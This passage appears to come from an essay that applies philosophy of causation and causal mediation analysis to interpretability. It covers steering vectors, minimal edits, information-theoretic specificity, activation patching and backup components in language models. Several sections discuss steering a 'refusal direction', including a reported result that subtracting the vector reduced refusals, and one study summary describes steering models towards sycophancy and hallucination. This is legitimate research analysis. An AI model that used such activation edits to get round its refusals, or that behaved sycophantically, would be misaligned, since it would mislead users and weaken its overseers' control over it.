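These philosophers were not writing about steering. What follows extends their arguments to an invented case.

Suppose v is a unit vector, and a model refuses a request whenever the activation's projection on v (how far it extends along v) exceeds 3 at a certain layer and token. On a harmless request the projection is 1, and the model answers. A researcher adds 7v, which raises the projection to 8, and the model refuses. The researcher also knows of nine other ways to make the model refuse this request, six of them edits at other layers and three of them instructions a user could add to the prompt.

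We can test possible explanations of why the model refused rather than answered by checking what they imply about projections of 5 and 2. The model would refuse at 5 and answer at 2.

| Explanation of the refusal | Implied result at 5 | Implied result at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The projection was 8 rather than some other number | Answer (false) | Answer (true) |
| The projection was 8 rather than 1 | None | None |
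| The projection exceeded 3 | Refusal (true) | Answer (true) |
| The projection was 8, and the model refuses above 3 | Refusal (true) | Answer (true) |
| Somebody used one of the ten edits or instructions | None | None |

Testing one coefficient and observing one refusal supports only the explanation "8 rather than 1", which is the steering equivalent of "scarlet rather than cyan". "The projection exceeded 3" is a better explanation, and so is one in Hitchcock's format, which gives both the exact value and the rule.

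By Blanchard's reasoning, the list of ten is a poor explanation of this refusal, even though it covers the most ways of producing one. The researcher could have used any of the ten with or without the others. Removing the added vector would have brought the answer back, but deleting an instruction that nobody had given would have done nothing. The list does not tell us which of these interventions would have worked.

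Such a list can still be a useful clue. If the three instructions also raise the projection above 3, then "the projection exceeded 3" describes what they have in common with the edit. If they produce refusals while the projection stays at 1, the model has at least one other mechanism for refusing.

The right level of detail also depends on the outcome. "The projection exceeded 3" is detailed enough for an outcome with two values, such as refusing or answering. Yu and colleagues measured moral ratings that rose roughly in a straight line as they increased the dose, so calling the dose "high" would leave out most of what they found. Some edits have several effects that need different levels of detail. If our invented model also starts to repeat itself when the projection exceeds 7, "it exceeded 3" explains the refusal but not the repetition. The exact value explains both, given a rule for each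 effect.

### What a minimal edit adds

Reducing an edit until it only just works is a good way to find the right level of detail. Our researcher knows that a coefficient of 7 produces a refusal and that 0 does not, and can keep testing the midpoint between the smallest success and the largest failure:

| Coefficient | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 4.50 | Refusal |
| 1.75 | 2.75 | Answer |
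| 2.63 | 3.63 | Refusal |
| 2.19 | 3.19 | Refusal |
| 1.97 | 2.97 | Answer |

After five trials, the researcher knows that the boundary between the two outcomes in the contrast is somewhere from 2.97 to 3.19. The researcher can then replace "8 rather than 1" with a description close to "it exceeded 3".

The largest edit that fails matters as much as the smallest edit that succeeds. "The projection was 3.19" is no more proportional than "the projection was 8", because both name one exact value among many that would have produced a refusal. The model answered at 2.97 and refused at 3.19, which places the threshold between those values. A researcher who publishes only the smallest successful edit leaves out half of the evidence for where the threshold is.

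This method also assumes a single boundary. At a projection of 20, the model might produce gibberish instead of a refusal. The general rule that projections above 3 cause refusal would then be false, and reducing the edit from 8 would not reveal this. Finding the upper boundary requires testing larger edits too.

### Whether v is the right variable

We can find a threshold along almost any direction that affects the output, whether or not the unedited model uses that direction. The three-number network has real thresholds along a1, a2 and the mixed direction (1, 2, 0)/√5. A minimal edit shows where the boundary lies along the chosen direction, but not whether that direction was a good choice.

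Proportionality can even favour the wrong direction. Call the projection on (1, 2, 0)/√5 p. Since

2·a1 + 4·a2 = 2√5·p

the rule "Spanish when p exceeds 0.224" holds for every activation the network could have. The rule "Spanish when a1 exceeds 0.5" does not, because it fails when a1 is 0 and a2 is 1. The mixed direction therefore gives a fuller account of what the reply depends on, even though a1 does all the work on ordinary prompts.

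McDonald's requirement helps a little. If we consider only activations from ordinary prompts, a2 has just one value, so it does not qualify as a variable. But a1 and p both remain candidates, since each perfectly separates Spanish prompts from English ones.

Blanchard's principle about misleading suggestions gives a clearer answer if a1 and a2 can each be only 0 or 1. The reply is then in Spanish exactly when at least one of them is 1. On a Spanish prompt, changing a1 to 0 would make the reply English, but changing a2 to 1 would leave it in Spanish, so "a1 was 1" is a better explanation than "a1 or a2 was 1". If a2 can also be negative, the argument against citing a2 no longer works, because changing a2 to −0.3 gives a score of −0.2 and an English reply. Which explanation is better therefore depends on which values we allow a2 to have, and proportionality alone does not tell us which values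 to allow.

Researchers can at least test whether a direction leaves out something that matters. If refusal depends only on the projection on v, the rest of the activation should be irrelevant once the projection is fixed, just as the positions of the molecules are irrelevant to gas pressure. They could hold the projection at 2 and copy in the rest of the activation from many other prompts. If the model ever refused, refusal would have to depend on something besides the projection on v. This test can reject a bad candidate, but more than one candidate may pass it, as both a1 and p would with activations from ordinary prompts.

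### Are causal variables subjective?

According to a recent argument about interpretability, no causal method can fill this gap, because the choice of variables is unavoidably subjective. Researchers must define their variables before they can use causal inference, and its mathematics can't provide or check those definitions. Somebody who claims that an attention head makes a model truthful has already decided what counts as truthful. There are countless other definitions, each with its own causal hypotheses, and ultimately we can judge a definition only by looking at examples and deciding whether it fits. Researchers should therefore consider publishing how they defined and labelled their variables at least as important as publishing their code.

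Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, they argue that causal inference specifies what makes a mapping from activations to high-level structures valid, and what data or assumptions researchers need to find a valid one. The two positions are partly compatible, because researchers still have to choose the assumptions.

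The philosophical debate supports part of the case that the right level of detail is subjective. Franklin-Hall showed that interventionism itself does little to restrict the choice of variables, and Blanchard's reply does not provide a way to generate good ones. Our interests also determine what we want to explain, and therefore how much detail we need. Someone who cares only whether the model refuses can ignore differences that matter to someone studying how politely it refuses.

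Once we have chosen the outcome, however, it is a fact about the model that it refuses at 5 and answers at 2. Describing the cause as "8 rather than some other number" wrongly implies that the model would not refuse at 5, whatever our interests. Two researchers can prefer different variables, as Hitchcock and Yablo do for the falling picture, and still agree about every intervention. If their variables lead to different predictions, they can test those predictions by experiment.

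A causal claim can be relative to a set of variables without being subjective. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) recounts that Woodward originally defined causation relative to such a set and later removed this relativity from his most general notion of a cause. Even under the original definition, people who choose a set of variables don't also choose which causal claims are true relative to it.

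The argument is strongest against variables such as "truthfulness". According to *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice*, many philosophers and practitioners of causal inference accept that we should study the effect of X on Y only if we have well-defined interventions on X. Obesity is a familiar problem case because diet, exercise and surgery can all reduce someone's weight but may affect their life expectancy differently. "Make the model more truthful" has the same problem until somebody specifies how, for example by setting the projection on v to 8 and leaving the rest of the activation alone.

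In the threshold example, the subjective part is mostly the name we give to v. The researcher might call it the refusal direction, but it could instead track whether a request seems harmful, or only how stern the reply should sound. People have to decide what these words mean, and publishing the definitions would help others check them. Even so, the names lead to different predictions. If v tracks harmfulness, raising the projection should make the model more likely to say, when asked, that a harmless request is harmful. If v tracks only sternness, raising the projection should make the model's replies sterner even when it does not refuse.

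## Specificity: fine control, a mere switch, or side effects?

Side effects, such as sterner replies from a vector meant to produce refusals, are relevant to how specific a cause is. But Woodward uses "specificity" in two senses, and a steering vector can be highly specific in one sense but not in the other.

### Fine control and single effects

In one sense, a cause is specific if it gives fine control over its effect. Woodward connects this with David Lewis's notion of influence. A cause has a lot of influence if it has many possible states and most of them lead to different states of the effect. Weber's example, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, is a light dimmer, which has more influence over a room's brightness than a toggle switch does. Woodward's example is a radio, whose tuning dial has more influence over what we hear than its on–off switch does.

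In the other sense, a cause is specific if it has only one effect, and that effect has only one cause. Blanchard (2022) explains in *Specificity of association in epidemiology* that this is always relative to a range of variables. Smoking is not specific in this sense, because it causes heart disease and many cancers, and lung cancer has other causes.

Yu and colleagues tried many coefficients to test for fine control of moral ratings. A researcher can also test whether an edit has only one effect, for example by checking whether a refusal vector also harms the model's arithmetic.

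A cause can lack the second kind of specificity and still be a cause. In the 1950s, some epidemiologists wrongly doubted that smoking caused lung cancer because it was also associated with many other diseases. But specificity can be good evidence when we find it. Blanchard discusses an example from the epidemiologist Noel Weiss. Cyclists who wear helmets have fewer head injuries, but perhaps they are more careful riders. If so, they should have fewer injuries of every kind. If the helmets themselves protect people, only head injuries should be less common.

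Researchers who steer a model decide when to add the vector, so they don't have to worry that the cases with the vector already differed from those without it. But the vector may merely disturb the model. They can check for this by testing the model on unrelated tasks, because a disturbed model should get worse at many of them.

Blanchard adds that the variety of the effects matters, a factor Woodward's account leaves out. A vector that produces both refusals and apologies may well act on a single concept, but it is harder to think of one concept that would explain both refusals and arithmetic mistakes.

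### Measuring specificity in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, use information theory to measure fine control. The entropy H of a variable is how uncertain we are about its value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice between four equally likely options has 2 bits. The specificity of a cause C for an effect E is the mutual information between interventions on C and the value of E:

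I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E|Ĉ)

The hat means that an experimenter sets C instead of just observing it. H(E|Ĉ) is the uncertainty about the effect E that remains once we know the setting, so I(E; Ĉ) is how much that knowledge reduces our uncertainty about E.

For the one-to-one sense, Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, proposes a different quantity:

VI(E; Ĉ) = H(E|Ĉ) + H(Ĉ|E)

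The term H(E|Ĉ) is above zero if one setting can lead to several outcomes, and H(Ĉ|E) is above zero if several settings can lead to the same outcome. A VI of 0 therefore means every setting has its own outcome, and higher values mean less specificity. To compare causes with different numbers of settings, Bourrat divides VI by the joint entropy of the cause and the effect, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

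Suppose a researcher tests four equally likely doses of a steering vector, and repeating a dose always gives the same output. H(E|Ĉ) is then 0, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the outputs.

| Outputs from the four doses | Mutual information (bits) | VI (bits) | VI divided by joint entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different outputs | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two outputs, from two doses each | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
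| One output from three doses, another from the fourth | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.59 |
| The same output from all four | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The 0.81 comes from −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼.

The last three rows could all describe the same model. The model with the refusal threshold refuses a harmless request only when the coefficient on v exceeds 2. Coefficients of 0, 1, 3 and 4 give two answers and two refusals, or 1 bit. Coefficients of 0, 0.5, 1 and 3 give 0.81 bits. Coefficients of 3, 4, 5 and 6 are all past the threshold and give 0 bits, even though v can switch refusals on and off. This is why Griffiths and colleagues hold that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. A figure in bits means little unless the researcher also reports which coefficients were possible and how likely each was.

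The choice of distribution has caused a dispute in biology. Fruit fly cells can splice the RNA copies of a gene called DSCAM in 38,016 ways, each of which can produce a different protein. Griffiths and colleagues calculated that splicing has 15.2 bits of specificity for the protein in a fly's neurons. They gave the DNA 0 bits because they assumed that it is the same in every neuron. Weber objects that this counts only the variation that occurs in those cells. He would count any variation that natural processes have a non-negligible probability of producing and that lets the rest of the organism function normally. DNA sequences could vary in many more ways by this standard, but he argues that the splicing machinery could produce hardly any new variants from the same gene.

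The same choice matters for the three-number network. Suppose half of all prompts are in Spanish, and a2 is 0 as usual. Then a1 has 1 bit of specificity for the language of the reply, and a2 has none. If a researcher instead sets a1 and a2 independently to 0 or 1 at random, each has 0.31 bits, so a2 looks as important as a1, even though the network normally uses only a1. Weber's standard, applied to networks, would presumably favour the values that ordinary prompts produce.

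Neither measure detects side effects by itself. Woodward mostly applies the one-to-one idea to separate variables, such as smoking and several diseases, whereas Bourrat applies it to the values of one cause and one effect. The VI between a vector's dose and a model's refusals could therefore be 0 even if the vector ruined the model's arithmetic, so researchers have to measure arithmetic separately.

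### Permissive and instructive causes

In 1924, the embryologists Spemann and Mangold transplanted a cluster of cells into a salamander egg, which then developed into an embryo with two heads. Later experiments showed that the surrounding cells already had the ability to build a head. The transplant had only released that ability, and had not supplied the instructions as biologists first supposed. Biologists call a cause *permissive* if it releases an existing ability and *instructive* if it determines what develops.

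A steering vector that makes a model write Chinese looks permissive, because the model could already write Chinese.

Woodward suggested that permissive causes are simply less specific than instructive ones. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, argues that comparing the specificity of two causes does not capture the distinction. He imagines a board with two slots at the top, four buckets at the bottom, and pins in between. A ball dropped into a slot bounces off the pins and lands in a bucket. The slots represent the signal that a cell receives, and the pins represent its genes. Across the 3,306,664 pin layouts Calcott simulated, the layout had 0.26 bits of specificity for the bucket, while the choice of slot had 0.67. By this measure the pins seem less instructive than the slots.

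Calcott solves this by looking at a different effect. The pins determine how the slots are connected to the buckets, and they have about 8.2 bits of specificity for that connection. With some layouts, each slot always sends the ball to one particular bucket. He calls a cause *precise* if its setting fully determines the effect. A cause can have a lot of influence without being precise. For example, a faulty radio dial might have 100 settings, each of which picks randomly between two stations of its own. It would have 6.6 bits of specificity, but its setting would not fully determine the station. For Calcott, a permissive cause is a precise switch that exists only because an instructive cause has set it up.

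Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, replies that Calcott overlooked Woodward's one-to-one sense. Precision requires each setting to have one outcome, and one-to-one specificity also requires each outcome to come from one setting. Bourrat thinks we can compare causes directly using both of his measures. A permissive cause has less influence than an instructive one and is less one-to-one.

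He tests this on the radio, assuming that it is on half of the time:

| Radio | Mutual information: switch, dial | Normalised VI: switch, dial |
|---|---|---|
| 8 stations | 1 bit, 1.5 bits | 0.600, 0.625 |
| 16 stations | 1 bit, 2 bits | 0.67, 0.60 |

With 16 stations, the switch is permissive by both measures. With eight, the dial still has more influence than the switch, but the switch is slightly more one-to-one. Bourrat accepts that the distinction loses its appeal for a dial with fewer than ten positions. This is strange because adding a few stations to a radio doesn't change what its power switch does.

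Calcott (2019), in *Further clarification on permissive and instructive causes*, also objects that Bourrat gives no good reason to think his measure tracks what interests biologists. Bourrat replies in *Being Precise about Precision and One-to-One Specificity* that precision is not really a different notion for Calcott's purposes, and that the board is not a better model than an extended version of the radio.

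Part of the disagreement may be about words. Calcott calls the signal permissive and the cell's existing organisation instructive. In Bourrat's main example, tissue develops into a lens when it receives a signal from the developing eye. He calls this signal instructive and the supporting material around the cells permissive.

Calcott's usage is more helpful for steering, because we want to know where the details of the steered behaviour come from. A model's weights are like the pins, and steering is like choosing a slot. Steering can show that the model has a switch for Chinese, but we would have to look at the weights to explain why the switch produces fluent Chinese rather than gibberish.

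### Comparing steering vectors with matched controls

The best way to test whether a particular direction matters is to compare it with other edits of similar strength. Raj (2026) did this in *How Far Can You Steer?* for contrastive activation addition. Like Yu and colleagues' method, it builds steering vectors from differences between average activations, here between answers that show a behaviour and answers that lack it. The study covered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts).

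Raj first chose the layer where steering had the largest effect on each behaviour. Raj then chose the coefficient between −2 and 2 that gave the largest gain in the intended direction without risking a loss of more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three tests, one each of general knowledge, science and common sense. These settings were then fixed and tested on new questions, so that settings that had done well by chance would not inflate the results.

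This produced 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and coefficient. On the new questions, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 12.4 percentage points, compared with 12.5 on the questions used to choose the settings.

For each of the 109 settings, Raj tested 20 control vectors of each of three kinds:

- **Random directions of the same length.** These test whether any push of that size would work.
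- **Directions from shuffled labels.** Raj used the same pairs of answers, but swapped the labels at random in about half of them.
- **Random directions that cause equal disturbance elsewhere.** Raj adjusted their strength until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did.

The average gain from all three kinds was about zero, and it never exceeded 0.014 in any individual model. A generic disturbance therefore cannot explain the effect of the real vectors.

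The averages hide some variation, though. The real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the same-length random controls in 105 of the 109 settings, and of the equal-disturbance controls in 92. For shuffled labels, it did so in only 79. In Llama 3.1, it was 17 of 32. One likely reason is that a shuffled vector still consists of differences between the same pairs of answers. It can therefore point partly along the real direction or partly against it, and these effects cancel out when we average them. (Raj warns that 20 controls are too few to treat the percentile as a proper significance test.)

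Raj also cautions that these results do not make a steering direction "a unique mechanistic representation of the behavior". The controls test whether the direction works better than random or mislabelled ones, but not whether another well-chosen direction would work equally well or whether the unedited model uses this one. For example, the mixed direction (1, 2, 0)/√5 in the three-number network would do better than most random directions, even though it is mostly dormant.

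### Dose and side effects in the same study

Most of Raj's tests were multiple choice. For three behaviours, Raj also had the models write free-form replies to 24 prompts each, and another language model scored the replies from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. The averages across the four models were:

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
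| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

The sycophancy vector gave graded control, at least across these three settings. The refusal vector reduced refusals but did not increase them. Steering in either direction raised the hallucination score, which looks more like disruption than control. The samples are small, and nobody checked the scores against human judgements.

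The same hallucination vectors did much better on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where they moved the answers in the intended direction in seven of eight cases. How finely a vector controls "hallucination" therefore depends on how the researcher measures it.

Steering also had side effects. Even when losses on the three general tests were limited to 3 percentage points, it lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by an average of 10 points. The mathematics test had only 64 problems, so the drop was clear in just 14 of 56 conditions. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6% on average, and larger edits tended to raise it more.

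Raj also steered each behaviour and measured the other six. At the depth where these unintended changes were largest, a little under halfway through the network, they averaged about 0.036 in probability. At the other depths they were 0.016 or less. (Raj used a fixed dose for this, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 0.124.)

The vectors therefore don't each affect only one behaviour, but they still cause the behaviours, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though it also causes other diseases. The side effects are a bigger problem for the labels. If adding "the sycophancy direction" also makes a model worse at mathematics, the direction probably includes something besides sycophancy, or the edit disrupts unrelated later computation. A short list of tests cannot rule out such side effects, since the settings that Raj chose to protect three abilities still harmed others.

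### Replacing a vector with one from another example

A random vector is a fairly easy control to beat. A vector produced by the same procedure from a different example is a more demanding one. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer*, in experiments that transfer information from one model to another. They took the difference between a model's activations for two possible answers, converted it to fit a second model, and added it to that model's activations.

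In one task, the models judged actions in short stories about social norms. The researchers used the answer key to point every vector towards the correct answer, and gave all the vectors for each receiving model the same length. They then compared the vector from the current story with one from another story with the same correct label.

In a group of three models related to Qwen, a generic vector pointing towards the correct answer multiplied the odds of that answer by about 7, which counts as successful steering by the usual standard. But the current story's vector did no better than another story's (a difference of −0.012 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from −0.45 to 0.40), so there is no sign that the details of the current story mattered. A vector with thousands of numbers can apparently act as a two-way switch between answers.

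This was not true of the mixed group of a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen model, where using the current story's vector instead of another's multiplied the odds of a correct answer by almost 7. Accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 84.9% for the vector from the most similar story with the same label. In a second task, choosing the right ending for a story, the Qwen group showed a small advantage for current vectors and the mixed group showed no clear one, but accuracy did not improve in either group. Xie and colleagues chose the direct comparison for the Qwen group in the first task only after seeing results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

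Raj's three controls could not have distinguished these cases, because a generic push towards the correct answer would easily beat random vectors even if it carried no information about the story.

### What a switch can explain

Someone might object that explaining a behaviour does not require fine control over it, because a switch can explain why the behaviour occurs at all. For example, a radio is playing rather than silent because somebody turned it on, and the position of the dial is irrelevant.

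This is correct, and the information measure is consistent with it. An outcome with only two values has an entropy of at most 1 bit. If an edit fully determines whether a model refuses or answers, no other cause could have more specificity for that outcome, however many settings that cause had. Lack of fine control is therefore not a fair criticism of a refusal vector when the question is only why the model refused rather than answered.

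A vector for Chinese can explain why the model wrote in Chinese rather than another language, but not why it wrote different Chinese sentences on two prompts. The vector was the same both times, so the prompts and the weights account for that difference.

A switch may work perfectly even if the network never uses it. On an English prompt, setting a2 to 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.4 gives two English replies and two Spanish ones. If these four values are equally likely, a2 has 1 bit of specificity for the language, the maximum for a two-way choice. But on an ordinary Spanish prompt, the network produces its Spanish reply through a1, not a2.

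## The view that the edit must act through the model's own mediator

On a stricter view, an edit explains ordinary behaviour only if it changes a mediator, a variable that carries the effect of the input in unedited runs. Changing a1 meets this condition, but changing a2 does not, because a2 never varies on ordinary prompts. It makes no difference how small the edit is or how fine the control.

Causal mediation analysis makes this view precise. James Robins, Sander Greenland and Judea Pearl developed it to answer questions such as how a drug works.

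### Total, direct and indirect effects

In one of Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Suppose the drug alone adds 5 points to a patient's health score and the aspirin subtracts 2. The drug's total effect is 3 points, its direct effect is 5, and its indirect effect through aspirin is −2.

For a network, let x and x′ be two prompts. Z(x) is the value of a possible mediator on prompt x, and Y(x, z) is the output on prompt x when an experimenter sets the mediator to z. Changing the prompt from x to x′ has three effects:

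- Total effect: Y(x′, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x))
- Natural direct effect: Y(x′, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x))
- Natural indirect effect: Y(x, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x))

To measure the direct effect, we change the prompt but hold the mediator at the value it had on the old prompt. To measure the indirect effect, we keep the old prompt but set the mediator to the value it has on the new prompt. This second procedure is activation patching.

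In the three-number network, let x be an English prompt, x′ a Spanish one and Y the score:

| Possible mediator | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| a2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Projection on (1, 2, 0)/√5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

As expected, a1 carries the whole effect and a2 carries none of it. But the mixed direction also appears to carry the whole effect, since patching it adds (0.2, 0.4, 0) to the English activation and raises the score from −1 to 1. The patch works mainly by setting a2 to 0.4, which no ordinary prompt does. Supporters of the view therefore need a further condition, such as that an ordinary prompt could have produced the patched activation.

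### Why steering does not measure these effects

A steering experiment compares the output at h + αv with the output at h on the same prompt. It does not use the second prompt, x′, so the result is not a total, direct or indirect effect of changing the input.

In a network this simple, an indirect effect is how far the change of prompt moves the variable multiplied by how strongly the output responds to the variable. For a1 this is 1 × 2 = 2, and for a2 it is 0 × 4 = 0. Steering measures only how strongly the output responds. Adding 1 to a2 raises the score by 4, which is twice the total effect of changing the prompt's language, so it cannot be a share of that effect. Even for a1, the right variable, the result depends on the steering coefficient. Adding 3 to a1 raises the score by 6, although its indirect effect is 2.

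Steering comes closest to mediation analysis when v is the difference between average activations on two kinds of prompt and α is 1. The edit then moves the activation about as far as changing the prompt would. But researchers usually tune α to get the behaviour they want, and the result then no longer estimates how much of the prompt's effect passes along v.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, draws a similar distinction. Replacing an activation with a constant shows whether a component affects the behaviour at all, whereas replacing it with the value from a minimally different prompt shows which components respond to that difference.

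### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues introduced mediation analysis to the study of language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They wanted to know which parts of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, make it associate professions with genders.

Vig and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The nurse said that". It assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They repeated this with 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The average total effect in the small version of GPT-2 was 112, compared with 0.12 in the same network with random weights, so the bias came from training.

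To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it has for "man". Setting 4% of the neurons this way matched the effect of setting them all. For attention heads, they used a different task, with prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changed "she" to "he". Ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of all 144. The other 134 can still matter, because many heads reduce the effect and partly cancel the rest.

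In the small model, the neurons' indirect effects summed to only 4.0 when tested one at a time, but their joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another. Some of the gap may come from measuring effects as ratios, though. If each neuron independently multiplied the ratio by slightly more than 1, small effects that sum to 4.0 would together produce about e⁴ − 1, or 54. Vig and colleagues report that their findings also hold with other measures. The heads' separate effects summed to within about 11% of their joint effect.

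The comparison with "man" also limits the conclusion, because "man" is male by definition, whereas "nurse" is only stereotypically female. A neuron with a large indirect effect carries some of the difference between the two words, and what it carries may include more than the stereotype.

### Choosing a mediator

Since then, researchers have tried many kinds of mediator, and Mueller and colleagues organise their survey around the choice of mediator. Whole layers are easy to test but uninformative, because everything the model computes from the prompt passes through each layer. A layer's indirect effect therefore always equals the total effect.

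Neurons and attention heads are smaller, and researchers can test them one by one, but directions often match human concepts better. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers have to train an extra tool to find them, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder, and it may pick up patterns that the model does not use. Mueller and colleagues warn that probes in particular produce many false positives, and recommend measuring the indirect effect of any direction a probe finds.

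They think the best choice depends on the goal. Someone with no hypothesis about how a model does a task might start with directions from a sparse autoencoder, while someone who has a definite hypothesis could search for a subspace that plays the role the hypothesis predicts. Neurons, heads or whole layers may be good enough for editing a model. Researchers still lack agreed ways to compare these options, since most studies design their own evaluations and compare only methods that use the same kind of mediator.

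### Patching in two directions

Activation patching needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that it matters which activation goes into which run. *Denoising* puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the clean activation it replaces was necessary for the behaviour.

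The two can give different results. Suppose components A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and C computes the output from them. If C is an AND gate, it outputs 1 only when both are 1, whereas an OR gate needs only one of them to be 1.

| Gate | Clean A in the corrupted run | Corrupted A in the clean run | A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Output stays 0 | Output falls to 0 | Necessary, not sufficient |
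| OR | Output rises to 1 | Output stays 1 | Sufficient, not necessary |

Indirect effects alone can fail to identify a mediator. If we start from the corrupted prompt, denoising A measures its natural indirect effect, which is 0 for the AND gate, even though A is part of how the prompt affects the output. Noising A measures the total effect minus the direct effect, which is 1 for the AND gate and 0 for the OR gate. The two measures agree only when the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Vig and colleagues found that this was roughly true for the attention heads in GPT-2, but it need not be true in a network with gates.

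"Sufficient" also needs careful interpretation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", but only because the neuron's clean value already reflects the clean head and both words. Noising shows that the neuron, the head and both words are all necessary.

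Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extend the argument to circuits, the sets of connected components that perform a task. They argue that noising recovers all the inputs to AND gates but not to OR gates, and that denoising does the reverse. Both recover inputs whose effects add up. The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour needs only one input to each OR gate, so searching for it will leave out real causes.

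Chen and colleagues therefore run both kinds of patching and compare the results. In GPT-2 Small, the OR gates they found almost always joined components with the same function, while AND gates tended to join components with different functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly recommends combining patching with ablation and checking the results on new prompts.

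### Backup components

When any one of several components can produce a behaviour, as in an OR gate, ablating one of them makes its effect look weaker than it is. The best-known case is GPT-2 Small's handling of sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The model predicts "Mary" partly because attention heads called name movers copy her name to the end. When researchers ablate a name mover, other heads make up for part of the lost effect.

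Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups make up for about 70% of the loss. If a head adds 10 to the score for "Mary" and the backups restore 7, ablating the head lowers the score by only 3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this kind of compensation in many later layers of several models, but it was noisy and varied from head to head.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found compensation when models recall facts. It raises the question of whether the output is due to the component that acts in the intact network or to the ones that compensate after the ablation. On the mediator view, it is due to the first. Philosophers call this problem preemption. If Suzy's rock breaks a window that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later, we still say that Suzy broke it. Interventionists usually handle such cases by holding the backup fixed at its actual value.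 In a network, we could freeze the later heads at their values from the unedited run and then ablate the name mover, which would give the full 10.

More recent work suggests that many backups were active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal λ in these core neurons, where 1 is the ordinary value, −1 is the value for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 directions that the core neurons could influence supported the correct verdict:

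E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when λ is 0, and γ is how strongly it follows the core neurons. Ahmad and colleagues found that E followed a roughly straight line, whereas it would stay flat and then rise if a direction switched on only when the core signal was lost. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81 directions, and negative in 52 of these. These 52 "counterweights" oppose the core neurons in ordinary runs, and do so less strongly when the core signal is removed. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task fitted the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

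Ablating a head that writes +10 while a counterweight writes −7 produces the same drop of 3 as ablating a head with a backup that switches on, but for a different reason. The head's total effect through all routes is 3, made up of a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −7, much like the drug and the aspirin. The ablation understates only the direct effect.

Ahmad and colleagues also show that ablating a neuron may do more than remove its signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones. On a true statement, setting it to 4 removes the difference (λ = 0), and setting it to 2 reverses it (λ = −1). Ablating it to 0 gives λ = −2, which is outside the range that these statements produce. Their evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, so it is too early to say that most backups work this way.

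### Readable information that does not control behaviour

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether a model acts on information that researchers can read from its activations. They used the realization effect from behavioural economics, which is people's tendency to take more risk after a paper loss, when they still hold the losing investment, than after a realized loss, when they have closed the account.

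Walsh and Barkett took 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was paper or realized, and computed the average difference between their activations at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Projections onto this direction separated the two kinds of prompt, including new prompts written by another model, but did not predict behaviour. Within matched pairs, the difference in projection correlated at 0.072 with the difference in wagers and at 0.001 with the difference in the risk level the model chose.

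They then steered along the direction on 648 prompts that asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "realized", but it also rose by 12 when they steered towards "paper", so the direction did not control the size of the wager.

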